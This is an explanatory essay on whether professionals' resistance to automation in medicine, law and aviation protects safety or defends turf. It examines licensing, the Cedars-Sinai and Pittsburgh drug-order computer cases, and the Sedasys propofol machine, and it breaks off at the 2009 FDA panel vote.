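# When professional resistance to automation works as a safety check: cases from medicine, law and aviation

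## How to tell a safety objection from a defence of turf

Professional resistance to automation is anything that members of a profession do to slow, limit, refuse or ignore an automated system in their own field. Doctors, nurses, lawyers and pilots have all resisted in this way, usually saying that the system was unsafe, and usually with their own income, jobs or status at stake. Well-known disputes include the doctors' revolt against a drug-ordering computer at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles, the long argument over how many pilots an airliner needs, and the quarrel over AI software that renews prescriptions in Utah. Some objections concern a failure that would hurt patients, clients or passengers. Others mainly keep work with the profession and make nobody safer, which critics call turf protection. Outsiders often cannot tell which kind an objection is when it is first raised.

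### How professions come to control work

In the United States the main instrument is the licence, a legal permission required to do the job. Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work* puts the share of American workers who need one at roughly 20%, while *Foxes at the Henhouse* (Allensworth, 2017) puts it at almost 30%. A licence usually carries a scope of practice, the tasks that only its holders may do. Software that reads a scan or drafts a will can run into these rules much as an unlicensed person would.

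According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, licensing tends to start when practitioners lobby a legislature for a law that sets up a board with power to write rules, admit newcomers and discipline members. Econlib's *Occupational Licensing* adds that entry requirements tend to tighten afterwards, while "grandfather clauses" exempt existing practitioners.

Members of the profession then hold most of the seats. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt, went through the statutes behind all 1,790 state licensing boards. The law requires 1,515 of them (85%) to have a majority of currently licensed practitioners, and it gives 1,397 (78%) explicit power to make rules. Her count leaves out state bar associations, so it understates how far professions regulate themselves. In 23 states, according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *Report shows special interests dominate licensing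 board nominations*, a trade association nominates some members of at least one board. (The foundation campaigns against such arrangements.)

Airline pilots hold federal certificates, so no state board of pilots protects their work. Their leverage comes from unions and seats on the committees that advise regulators. Nurses have licences and, in many hospitals, unions.

### The forms that resistance takes

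The most direct form of resistance is a formal veto. In Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), Allensworth recalls a Tennessee programmer who sold face-recognition software to schools and hospitals to keep out known sex offenders and others who should not be there. The state board for alarm installers decided that this was close enough to installing alarms to require a licence. Getting one would have taken months, competitors caught up, and the business effectively ended.

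Lobbying is slower and more common. *What tops the state advocacy agenda for doctors in 2026* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports that American doctors' state priorities include both health AI and "scope creep", their term for other clinicians taking over physicians' tasks.

Unions can strike and can negotiate contract limits on AI. Nurses at three private New York hospital systems walked out on 12 January 2026. *New York nurses union wins 12% raise, AI safeguards* (Marcelo and Peltz, 2026) reports that the resulting deals combined raises of more than 12% over three years with staffing increases and protections on AI. The union's own statement, NYSNA's *After 41 days, historic nurse strike ends*, describes the AI safeguards as the first in its contracts. In October 2026, about 1,500 nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a contract with a first agreement on AI, which protects both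 staffing ratios and nurses' clinical judgement, according to *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (Goldstein, 2026). This provision covers both the number of jobs and the quality of care, which are hard to separate because understaffing can endanger patients.

Quiet non-use is the hardest form of resistance to interpret, because professionals leave the tool alone or click past its advice without telling anyone why. *How Indian Dermatologists are Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Practice* (2026) asked dermatologists who did not use AI for their reasons. Among those with more than 20 years of practice, 64.3% lacked training or were unsure how to use the tools. Among those with five years or less, 22.8% had tried a few and were not impressed. Only the second reason is about the quality of the software. In interviews for *Why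 Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), clinicians mentioned malpractice liability and doubts about whether the models add anything, while the concern in law was that chats with an AI system are not confidential.

### Two theories of why professionals object

According to the safety theory, professionals resist automation because they see failures that makers and managers miss, and because they answer for the result. Pasquale, a law professor, gives one of the strongest statements of this theory in *The New Laws of Robotics*. His first proposed rule is that AI should complement professionals, not replace them, and he complains that too many technologists want to replace people quickly in fields that lack the data and algorithms to do the job well.

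Professionals' legal duties are another reason to listen to them. Haupt's *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* explains that a doctor or lawyer needs a licence to give advice, owes the client a fiduciary duty of loyalty and care, and faces a malpractice claim for advice below the profession's standard. The threat of discipline can correct a person's conduct but is unlikely to correct machine-learning software. Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) similarly argues that no application marketed as an "AI doctor" holds a medical licence or takes on a doctor's ethical duties. Public Citizen is a consumer organisation, so this argument does not come only from people with fees to protect. The professions also cite their expertise to defend their seats on boards. ARPL, a coalition of professions, warns that a board without subject experts could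 overlook details particular to each field.

The safety theory has weaknesses. Pasquale's rule rests partly on the value of meaningful work to professionals, which is a good reason to keep a job but not evidence that clients are safer. Liability is also an ambiguous motive, because courts judge malpractice largely by the profession's custom. As Haupt notes, a professional who departs from custom takes on extra legal risk, which is a reason to avoid any new tool, including a good one.

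According to the turf theory, licensed groups restrict competition in the name of safety. Allensworth makes the fullest case for it. She grants that self-regulation may bring expertise to decisions, but says it leads to a great deal of self-dealing, and she cites an estimate that licensing boards cost American consumers $116 billion a year. The US Supreme Court addressed this danger in 2015, when it held in a case about North Carolina's dental board that a board controlled by practitioners must have active state supervision or face antitrust suits. For her later book, *The Licensing Racket*, Allensworth attended hundreds of hours of board meetings and interviewed more than 180 people across 28 professions. She found that boards resisted outsiders on their turf but often protected the careers of dangerous practitioners among their own members. That double standard is probably the best evidence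 for the turf theory, because a board that cared only about safety would be strict with both outsiders and members.

Still, a count of board seats shows only that members had the opportunity to protect their trade, not whether they did so in any particular decision. The $116 billion figure comes from the extra wages that licensed workers earn, so it measures money moving from consumers to practitioners, not whether clients were safer. It also covers every licensed trade. Allensworth herself thinks licensing makes sense where a job is dangerous and takes professional judgement, which describes medicine and flying far better than hair braiding.

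The Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank, has turned this theory into a model bill, the *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026). The bill would license AI systems to provide care, require them to match or beat human safety benchmarks, and require a supermajority vote for any rule that narrows what they may do. Its aim is to base decisions on safety data rather than "professional turf wars". AFT's *Healthcare workers warn*, published by a union whose members include nurses, argues that the bill would weaken patient protections. A weakness of the supermajority rule is that it raises the bar equally for correct and selfish objections.

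### Why a mixed motive does not settle the matter

The same objection can be both a safety concern and a defence of turf. Allensworth named two concerns to Marketplace about contracts written by chatbots: that the customer will get bad advice, and that cheap contracts will undercut lawyers' bottom line. If the chatbot leaves out a clause that the customer needs, the advice is bad no matter who points out the omission or what they earn.

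If regulators dismissed every objection from people with a stake in the outcome, they would also have to dismiss the assurances of those who sell or buy the system, who have plenty at stake too. Workman (2026), in *Automating Licensed Professions*, observes of a federal bill on AI prescribing that a single AI deployment could do the prescribing of many people, at a cost they could not match. The people who know the work well enough to spot a subtle failure mostly make their living from it, so a regulator who waits for a disinterested expert may wait a long time.

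Motive does still matter, because a group that would object to anything tells listeners little by objecting. Resistance can be judged like an alarm, by comparing how often it occurs when there is a danger with how often it occurs when there is none.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that 30% of new systems are harmful, and that a profession objects to 95% of the harmful ones and 85% of the sound ones. The chance that a system is harmful, given an objection, is the share of all objections that land on harmful systems:

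(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.85) = 0.285 / 0.880 = 32%

Before the objection the chance was 30%, so the listener has learned almost nothing. Now suppose that a more selective profession objects to 80% of harmful systems and 20% of sound ones:

(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.240 / 0.380 = 63%

The selective profession misses more of the harmful systems, but its objections are much stronger evidence that a system is harmful. It is 4 times as likely to object to a harmful system as to a harmless one, while the profession that objects to nearly everything is only about 1.1 times as likely.

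| Per 1,000 new systems (invented) | Objects to nearly everything | Objects selectively |
|---|---|---|
| Objections to the 300 harmful systems | 285 | 240 |
| Objections to the 700 sound systems | 595 | 140 |
| Chance of harm after an objection | 32% | 63% |
| Chance of harm after silence | 12.5% | 10% |

If an objection amounts to a veto, the indiscriminate profession stops 45 more harmful systems than the selective one but also blocks 455 more sound ones. Indiscriminate objection is therefore better only if letting one harmful system through is at least about ten times as bad as losing one sound system. That might be true where a failure can kill hundreds of people at once, but it almost certainly isn't for a program that fills in forms.

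Real values for these rates are hard to find, and the closest evidence comes from attitude surveys. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 US prescribers about AI that prescribes without a clinician reviewing each decision. More than 83% opposed it for every kind of new prescription and for refills of high-risk drugs. For refills of low-risk drugs in uncomplicated patients, 23.5% were in favour. Opposition was weaker where the danger was smaller, as we would expect if the motive were safety, though even there most prescribers did not support the idea. The respondents were recruited through email lists and judged categories of drug, not actual systems that later turned out well or badly, so the survey cannot be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

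A regulator can use an objection much more easily when the objector names a failure that someone can test. If the objector says only "This is unsafe", the regulator has just the arithmetic above to go on. Anyone with access to the software can check the claim "This software renews a drug that nobody should renew without a blood test", and after the check the objector's motive hardly matters. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, the economists Milgrom and Roberts studied when a decision maker can rely on verifiable information from people with a stake. If the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed about both the issue and what the parties want, competition between the parties may be unnecessary. Otherwise, even competition is not generally enough. A regulator who does not know which failures to ask about therefore cannot rely only on the company and the profession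 arguing against each other.

### Overrides, and trusting a machine too much or too little

Resistance also happens one decision at a time. Many rules call for a human in the loop, an arrangement in which a person must review or approve a system's output before it takes effect. When that person decides against the system's recommendation, the decision is an override. An override is a small alarm, and the same arithmetic applies to it: a doctor who overrides everything gives no more warning than one who overrides nothing. (Experiments on how often overrides improve the result bear on the design of human oversight.)

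Reviewers can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, so a reviewer with this bias fails to object when there is a danger. LaRocco and colleagues describe it as clinicians deferring to an AI recommendation even when it is incorrect. Unwarranted distrust, which researchers call algorithm aversion, leads reviewers to raise false alarms. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) lists algorithm aversion among the reasons employees hesitate to rely on AI tools, even where the tools measurably improve performance.

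Some members of a profession may trust automation too much while others resist it too much. In its review of earlier studies, *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) associates automation bias with junior clinicians and scepticism with senior ones. Some studies suggest that experts reject advice that clashes with their intuition, while others suggest that they change their minds when the system shows evidence they can verify. If nobody at a hospital objects to a system, the reason may be that the system is good or that many of the clinicians are junior.

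### Five questions, and the missing comparison

Five questions help to sort one dispute from another.

1. What exactly did the profession object to, and could anyone test it?
2. Who stood to lose? This includes the maker and the employer as well as the profession.
3. What did independent evidence later show? The best kind is external validation, in which people other than the maker test a system on patients or sites other than those it was built on.
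4. Did the objection change the system? It may have led to a withdrawal or a repair, or to nothing.
5. What did the delay cost, and who paid? Patients who go without a useful tool pay, and so may clients of a profession on strike. During the New York walkout, hospitals brought in large numbers of temporary nurses in a demanding flu season, which worried some of the most vulnerable patients.

The fifth question is the hardest because answering it requires knowing what would have happened without the resistance. The Tennessee programmer's software might have kept dangerous people out of schools, or it might have turned away innocent parents whom it mistook for someone else. The board stopped it, so there are no records of either. When critics defeat a system early, there are no accidents or benefits to count. A system that survives has often changed along the way, and if its later record is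 good, the objections may have led to improvements or may have been groundless.

Sometimes an outside event removes the resistance and allows a rough comparison. According to Allensworth, licensing boards resisted telemedicine for years, until the COVID-19 pandemic made their arguments hard to sustain and they let doctors do more remotely. But the pandemic also made clinic visits riskier because patients could be infected there, so remote care that was the better choice in 2020 might not have been in 2015. Comparing a hospital that adopted a system over its doctors' protests with one that gave way is difficult for a similar reason, because the two probably differed before the argument began, in staff, money or the quality of the installation.

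## Hospital drug-order computers and the doctors' revolt at Cedars-Sinai

For most of the twentieth century, hospital doctors wrote orders for drugs and blood tests on paper charts, and clerks, nurses and pharmacists carried them out. With computerised physician order entry (CPOE, or order entry), the doctor types the order into a computer. The software can check it against the patient's other drugs and known allergies, show a warning, and send the order to the pharmacy or laboratory. Koppel, Metlay and colleagues (2005), in *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors*, list the expected advantages over paper, which include having no handwriting to decipher and getting orders to the pharmacy faster.

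Hospitals had strong reasons to install drug-order computers. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine concluded that avoidable medical errors killed up to 98,000 hospital patients a year. A 2000 California law then required hospitals to adopt plans, including new technology, to eliminate or substantially reduce medication errors by 2005.

### The withdrawal at Cedars-Sinai

Cedars-Sinai Medical Center, a large private hospital in Los Angeles, wrote its own order-entry software instead of buying a proven product. It turned on the system, called Patient Care Expert (PCX), in October 2002. By late January 2003, more than 400 of its doctors had voted to urge the hospital to stop using PCX until it fixed the problems, and the hospital suspended the system. The fullest account is Digital Health's *Cedars-Sinai Suspends Use of New Clinical IT System* (2003), which draws on the *Los Angeles Times*.

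The doctors complained mainly that orders took too long to enter. They also found the system rigid and its warnings intrusive. According to King's *Top five biggest healthcare IT blunders*, it could not handle many orders that doctors accept in ordinary practice, and its alerts were "trigger-happy". California Healthline's *Few Hospitals Installing Computerized Order Entry Systems* reports that doctors called the system "too great a distraction". They also said that treatment was going wrong. A patient with heart failure did not get the pills his doctor had ordered until he mentioned it to a nurse, and a baby reportedly received the local anaesthetic for a circumcision a day early.

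Doctors stood to lose time to PCX, which matters in private practice because nobody pays for the typing. Turf protection in its usual form doesn't explain their resistance, since PCX did not let anyone else do their work. The hospital also had a stake in the system. Doctors had heard that it cost $34 million, a figure that officials called too high, and *Doctors Making Transition Into Paperless World*, in the Los Angeles Business Journal, notes that Cedars-Sinai ranked among the country's 100 most "wired" hospitals.

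Hospital officials denied that PCX threatened safety but agreed that it was hard to use and that entering orders took too long. Their admission is stronger evidence against PCX than the two incidents, because paper systems also lose and mistime orders, and nobody reported how often such errors happened. But slow order entry only annoys doctors unless it delays patients' care.

After the doctors asked for a pause, the board put order entry on hold until at least 2006, according to California Healthline's *Cedars-Sinai Will Not Restart Computer Physician Order Entry System Before 2006*, while the computer staff worked on admissions, patient flow and billing. eWeek's *CPOE Failure Offers Lessons* (2004) reported that the hospital's own review had found problems in both clinical and administrative workflows.

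### The hospital that went ahead

In October 2002, the month PCX started, the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced a commercial order-entry system made by Cerner. It rolled out the system across the whole hospital in six days and kept it.

Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation*, later tested whether order entry had reduced deaths among children whom other hospitals had transferred to Pittsburgh for specialised care. They reviewed the records of 1,942 children, covering 13 months before the switch to order entry and 5 months after it. The death rate rose from 2.80% (39 of 1,394 children) to 6.57% (36 of 548). At the old rate, about 15 of the 548 would have died, roughly 21 fewer than did. After adjustment for other factors that predict death, the odds of dying were 3.28 times as high with order entry (95% confidence interval 1.94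 to 5.55).

The causes that the researchers suspected were mostly delays. The Hospitalist's *CODE PINK* (2006) and an interview with Joseph Carcillo, one of the researchers, in Relias Media's *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* describe how an urgent order travelled:

1. Staff could no longer enter orders while the child was on the way. They had to wait until the child had arrived and the admitting system held a record.
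2. The doctor then clicked through the screens, perhaps 10 to 20 clicks for a child coming into intensive care, where a handwritten order took seconds. The system lacked working order sets (ready-made groups of orders for common situations), and the screen sometimes froze.
3. A nurse had to activate the order.
4. The pharmacy reviewed and processed it, and during that time the doctor could not add further orders.
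5. Only then could the nurse collect the drug. Previously a nurse could make up urgent drugs straight away from a dispensing machine.

All this also took doctors and nurses away from the bedside. However, an earlier study at the same hospital had found significantly fewer injuries from drugs after order entry began. Both results can be true because the checks that catch a wrong dose take time, and a child who needs many drugs within minutes may be harmed more by the wait than helped by the check.

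Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006), in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, point out that the hospital changed several things at once, including moving drug dispensing from a satellite pharmacy to a central one and changing staff roles. *Does Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Kill Sick Kids?* (2007) adds that clinicians were trained three months before the launch, long enough to forget what they had learned. These are good reasons not to blame the software alone, but they are a weaker defence of the project, since the hospital made most of the changes in order to run the software.

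The researchers said that their design could not show cause and effect. The five months after the launch ran from October to March, so the season could have affected the result, but a comparison with the same five months a year earlier gave the same result. Chance is also unlikely to explain a rise of this size. Christopher Longhurst, a doctor who later ran a similar launch at Stanford, told Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013) that the whole rise fell in the first three months. The magazine reports that Pittsburgh's staff found the causes and reversed the rise. That pattern fits a bad installation better than an inherently deadly product.

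### Seattle and Stanford

Seattle Children's Hospital installed the same Cerner system a year later, after its leaders had discussed the problems with their counterparts in Pittsburgh. *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) describes the changes that resulted. Staff used standard order sets to cut typing time, they could still get emergency drugs outside the system, and the hospital stressed face-to-face communication between doctors and nurses.

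Among 2,533 admissions to Seattle's intensive care unit, the death rate fell from 4.22% in the 13 months before the launch to 3.46% in the 13 months after, a difference that could easily be chance. The 284 children who came from other hospitals are the closest match to the Pittsburgh group, and their death rate fell from 9.6% to 6.29%. At these rates, only about 20 of them died, too few to detect a small effect in either direction. But if the odds of death had risen as much as they did in Pittsburgh, the later rate would have been about 26%, and Del Beccaro and colleagues would very likely have detected the increase.

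Longhurst's hospital, Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford, started order entry in November 2007. It also used Cerner software, which it customised heavily. Because of the Pittsburgh paper, the project's managers included mortality among the 32 indicators they reported to the board. Over the next 18 months the adjusted death rate was 20% lower than before, which amounts to about 36 fewer deaths. The confidence interval ran from 0.8% to 40%, so the true effect could be close to zero.

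| Hospital | Patients counted | Death rate before | Death rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 1,942 transferred children | 2.80% | 6.57% |
| Seattle | 2,533 intensive care admissions | 4.22% | 3.46% |
| Seattle, transferred children only | 284 | 9.6% | 6.29% |
| Stanford | about 97,500 discharges | 1.01% | 0.72% |

The rows are not directly comparable. Before either hospital introduced computerized drug ordering, Seattle's transferred children were already dying at more than three times Pittsburgh's rate, partly because the Seattle study counted only intensive-care patients. Seven experts who compared the two studies in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates* called them "not contradictory, but almost non-comparable".

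The Stanford result has the same weakness as the Pittsburgh one, which is that other things changed at the same time. *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford, 2010) reports that the hospital was also introducing rapid response teams, changing its intensive care staffing and starting a residency for nurses. Anyone who dismisses the Pittsburgh deaths for this reason has to dismiss the lives saved at Stanford too.

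Deaths probably fell at Stanford because urgent drugs reached patients faster. Longhurst's team found that the time from order to administration for these drugs fell by 20%. They saw no significant change in harm from medication, which was already rare there, though reducing it is the usual reason to buy such a system. At the hospital where deaths rose, the system had made urgent treatment slower. Three hospitals are too few to prove that speed was the cause, but slowness was what the Cedars-Sinai doctors had complained about most.

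Studies at other hospitals mostly found no effect on deaths. *Implementation of computerized physician order entry for critical patients* reports no change in deaths in an emergency department, and cites a study of 1,291 children in intensive care that also found none. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system* reports that the adjusted odds of death in adult intensive care were almost identical before and after the system was introduced (a ratio of 0.98).

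### The errors that software helped to cause

Longhurst concluded that "it's not the software, it's how you implement it". Koppel and colleagues give some reason to doubt the first half of that claim. They studied the TDS system at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, a large teaching hospital, between 2002 and 2004. They interviewed and shadowed staff, and surveyed 261 doctors in training, 88% of those who regularly used the system. They found 22 ways in which it made medication errors more likely, and sorted them into two groups.

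The first group came from scattered information. If the usual dose of a drug was 20 or 30 mg but the pharmacy stocked 10 mg tablets, the screen showed 10 mg, and some doctors took that for the normal dose. In the previous three months, 73% of the doctors had used the screen to work out a low dose of a drug they seldom prescribed. Antibiotics needed fresh approval after three days, but the reminder was a sticker on the paper chart, which doctors working on the computer did not see. As a result, 83% had noticed unintended gaps in a patient's antibiotic treatment.

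The second group came from rules in the software that did not match how hospitals work. Seeing all of one patient's drugs could take 20 screens, and the patient's name did not appear on all of them, so 55% of the doctors reported trouble telling whom they were ordering for. When a patient went into surgery, the system cancelled the existing drugs. The surgeon's new orders stayed suspended until a nurse activated them, and the doctor then had to reactivate each one.

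The paper's abstract overstates how often doctors saw these risks. According to the abstract, three quarters of the doctors observed each risk at least weekly. But in the survey table, 49% had never been late in cancelling a drug because of the scattered display, and most of the others had been late less than once a week.

Defenders of order entry answered quickly. Eclipsys, the maker of TDS, replied that it was a first-generation product the company no longer sold (Chin, 2005, *Technology can cause medication errors, study finds*). David Bates, whose own research had found that order entry cut medication errors by up to 80%, objected that the study never measured whether errors went up or down overall. This is the more serious criticism, because paper orders cause errors too, and a system that introduces 22 new kinds of error could still greatly reduce the total. Koppel accepted that TDS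 was old but said he had seen newer systems introduce new errors too. Neither he nor Carcillo in Pittsburgh opposed order entry, although Carcillo doubted that it could work for patients who need many drugs quickly.

### Order entry since

In the early years, few hospitals followed Cedars-Sinai and Pittsburgh in adopting order entry. Less than 1% of private hospitals fully met the standard of the Leapfrog Group, an employers' organisation that wanted 75% of a hospital's doctors to order electronically. An average-sized hospital could expect to pay $7.9 million to install a system and $1.34 million a year to run it. Federal subsidies later made the systems more affordable, and order entry is now routine in American hospitals.

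The evidence that order entry reduces the errors it was meant to prevent is fairly good. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* pooled studies from acute care hospitals and found about half as many preventable drug injuries with order entry as with paper (a ratio of 0.47, with a confidence interval of 0.31 to 0.71). But only six studies measured injuries, most of the pooled studies were before-and-after comparisons, and the review excluded studies of children. The evidence for children is less clear. PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, summarises a study in which order entry reduced serious errors that nobody caught in time, but not injuries overall.

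Evidence on deaths is weaker. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients* sorted 54 results for electronic records, a broader category than order entry. Deaths fell significantly in 23, did not change significantly in 29 and rose in 2. This count gives small and large studies equal weight, but it suggests that the Pittsburgh outcome was rare.

The doctors' complaint about warnings has held up best. *Impact of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Coupled With Clinical Decision Support* explains that designers often set alerts to catch nearly every danger, which produces many false alarms. Doctors then get used to overriding alerts, and sometimes override one that mattered. Hospitals later had the same trouble with sepsis alerts. Removing useless alerts is hard because doctors disagree about which ones are safe to drop. In one experiment, a machine-learning model predicted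 with 91–96% accuracy which alerts doctors would override, but doctors sometimes override alerts they should follow. Some unnecessary alerts come from inaccurate records. A clinician interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* described patients whose itching from opioids had been recorded as an allergy, so every new opioid order set off a warning.

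Cedars-Sinai now uses such alerts. Its *Study: Patients Do Better When Physicians Follow Computer Alerts* describes pop-ups that warn doctors about tests and treatments of doubtful value. Doctors' own specialty societies wrote the advice behind them, which may help explain why this system survived. The better results may not be due entirely to the alerts, since doctors probably override them more often for unusual or very sick patients, who would do worse anyway.

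### Were the doctors right?

The doctors were probably right about PCX as it stood in January 2003. Its managers conceded that it was slow, the hospital's review found faults in the workflow, and the Pittsburgh figures give good reason to think that slow ordering can kill the sickest patients. But nobody measured deaths or drug injuries at Cedars-Sinai while PCX was in use, so nobody knows whether it hurt more people than paper did, or how much harm the withdrawal prevented. The Pittsburgh figures can't answer either question because they come from different software and from critically ill children.

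Later evidence on drug-order computers in general contradicts the claim that paper was safer, but the doctors had not argued that it was. They voted to stop one system until the hospital repaired it. Some of their complaints were about how it was installed, but others were about the software itself. Better training would not have removed its rigid order forms and excessive warnings.

The long delay is harder to defend. If a hospital using paper orders has 100 preventable drug injuries a year, a system as good as the pooled average would prevent about 53 of them, so a three-year pause would allow about 160 injuries that the system would have prevented. PCX would almost certainly have done worse than that average, so stopping it did much less harm than this at first. The harm grew with each year that Cedars-Sinai had no replacement, and the hospital's board, not the doctors' vote, put order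 entry off until at least 2006.

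## The Sedasys sedation machine and the anaesthesiologists

Sedasys was a machine that gave the sedative propofol to patients having routine examinations of the bowel or stomach, with no anaesthesiologist in the room. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, part of Johnson & Johnson, applied in 2008 to sell it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected the application in 2010 but approved the machine in 2013, and the company dropped it in 2016. Sedasys took over work that clinicians charge for, as Utah's later pilot of AI prescription renewals did, whereas the drug-order computer at Cedars-Sinai had taken up doctors' time.

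### Propofol and who may give it

In a colonoscopy, a gastroenterologist passes a camera through the large bowel to look for cancer and for polyps that may become cancerous. An upper endoscopy examines the gullet and stomach in the same way. American patients usually have sedation for both. In the older method, a nurse working under the gastroenterologist injects midazolam (a relative of Valium) and an opioid such as fentanyl. In the newer one, an anaesthesiologist or nurse anaesthetist gives propofol, which wears off much faster. HealthLeaders' *Anesthesia Meets Automation* (2015) reported that more and more patients and gastroenterologists were choosing the deeper sedation that anaesthesia staff provide.

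Propofol is hard to give safely because the dose that makes a patient drowsy is close to the dose that causes general anaesthesia, in which the patient can stop breathing. Unlike midazolam and opioids, propofol has no antidote, so if the patient stops breathing, somebody has to keep them breathing until the drug wears off. An anaesthesiologist named Sibert told HealthLeaders that "there's a fine line between breathing and not breathing" and that Cedars-Sinai had no plans to use Sedasys.

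For this reason propofol's label restricts the drug to people who have trained in general anaesthesia and take no part in the examination. In 2005 the American College of Gastroenterology petitioned the FDA to delete this warning, and the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) opposed the petition. The only witnesses on the question were three anaesthesiologists, one of whom ran a company that sold anaesthesia services to surgical centres, according to the ASA's *ASA Testifies Before FDA on Safe Use of Propofol* (2005). The FDA rejected the petition in August 2010 because it held that the risks of propofol justified the added cost of an anaesthesiologist (ASA, *FDA Upholds ASA Stance on Safe Use of Propofol*, 2010).

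Anaesthesia staff added a large cost to routine endoscopies. A 2010 study cited by HealthLeaders projected that the share of colonoscopies with an anaesthesiologist would rise from 23.9% in 2007 to 53.4% in 2015. Ethicon's 2010 press release, published by BioSpace as *Ethicon, Inc. Endo-Surgery Pleads With FDA Over Device Denial*, projected that the bill for anaesthesia staff at routine endoscopies could exceed $5 billion a year. Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) put the price of sedation at $2,000 per procedure with an anaesthesiologist and $150 to $200 with the machine. The $5 billion and $2,000 figures do not fit together well. Ethicon counted more than 12 million sedated endoscopies a year, and if anaesthesia staff attended half of them, $5 billion comes to about $830 each. The $2,000 is probably a high bill rather than a typical payment, but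 even $830 is several times the price of sedation with the machine.

### How the machine worked

Sedasys combined a drug pump with monitors for blood oxygen, heart rhythm, blood pressure and the carbon dioxide in the patient's breath, which shows whether the patient is breathing. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes its controls in detail:

1. The doctor or nurse entered a dose rate. The machine calculated a starting dose from the patient's weight, gave it over three minutes and then ran at the entered rate. The first rate could not exceed 75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. Anaesthesia staff commonly run propofol at 100 to 150.
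2. A handset tested whether the patient still responded. The patient heard a request, felt the handset vibrate and had to squeeze it. The machine used the responses to limit any increase in the dose.
3. Staff had to wait three minutes between increases. For a moment of discomfort they could press a button for a small extra dose, and then not again for 90 seconds.
4. The machine gave no propofol unless oxygen was available. It raised the oxygen flow from 2 to 8 litres a minute if blood oxygen fell below 96%, and to 12 litres at 88% or less.
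5. At 92% blood oxygen, or when breathing slowed, it paused the drug and restarted it at a lower rate once the patient recovered. If the patient got worse, it stopped the drug until a person restarted it by hand.

Alarms for blood pressure and heart rate only alerted the staff, because stopping the drug might be the wrong treatment for those problems.

The extra-dose button was a weak point. It still worked when a patient had low oxygen, had stopped breathing or no longer responded to the handset, although the machine warned staff during a breathing or oxygen alarm. Egan's *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation (CAPS)* describes a system that delivered propofol only by infusion, without boluses (single quick doses). But in the main trial, staff gave at least one such dose in 77% of colonoscopies, and these doses made up 27% of the propofol. Egan, an anaesthesiologist, had received consulting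 fees from Ethicon.

### The trial of 1,000 patients

Between March and October 2007, eight American centres randomly assigned 1,000 adults to sedation with Sedasys (496) or the older method of midazolam and an opioid (504). In both groups, a nurse without training in general anaesthesia gave the sedation under a gastroenterologist's supervision. Ethicon paid for the trial, and staff knew which treatment each patient was getting.

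The main measure combined how often, how far and for how long a patient's blood oxygen fell below 90%. A patient who spent 20 seconds at 85% would score roughly 100.

| | Colonoscopy, Sedasys | Colonoscopy, older drugs | Upper endoscopy, Sedasys | Upper endoscopy, older drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average oxygen score (lower is better) | 17.8 | 98.8 | 38.6 | 60.2 |
| Patients with low oxygen for over 15 seconds | 5% | 15% | 12% | 17% |
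| Patients who stopped breathing for over 30 seconds | 35% | 33% | 38% | 40% |
| Average minutes to recover | 2.7 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Doctors' satisfaction, out of 100 | 92 | 76 | 92 | 77 |

The difference in oxygen scores was statistically significant for colonoscopy but not for upper endoscopy. Two of the eight centres had much worse scores than the rest in both groups, and the colonoscopy result held up without them. It also held up without the 20% of colonoscopy patients in the comparison group who received larger single doses of midazolam than its label recommends.

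Some of the benefit probably came from the oxygen supply rather than better sedation. The trial required only 2 litres a minute for the comparison group, while the machine increased the flow as soon as a patient's oxygen level began to fall. Patients in the two groups stopped breathing about equally often, which fits this explanation. A hospital could get much of this benefit by giving everyone more oxygen.

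Ethicon stressed in its press release that staff reported low oxygen as an adverse event once with Sedasys and 27 times with the older drugs. The monitors showed a smaller relative difference, recording low oxygen in 35 patients with Sedasys and 80 with the older drugs. This is probably because staff knew which treatment each patient received and had some discretion over what to report. In total, the trial recorded 34 adverse events with Sedasys, none of them serious, and 48 without it.

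One result favoured the older drugs. Twelve Sedasys patients (2.4%) went into deeper sedation than intended, against five (1.0%) in the comparison group. The FDA's *SEDASYS Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation System* (2011) reports that five of the Sedasys patients were briefly under general anaesthesia, against one in the comparison group. Numbers this small could differ by chance, but anyone familiar with propofol would expect a difference in this direction.

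### Refusal, appeal and approval

On 28 May 2009, after hearing the ASA's objections, an FDA advisory panel voted 8–2 to recommend approving Sedasys with conditions. It voted 10–0 that one person should do nothing but watch the machine and the patient's airway. According to Ethicon, it also voted 9–1 that the team did not need training in general anaesthesia.

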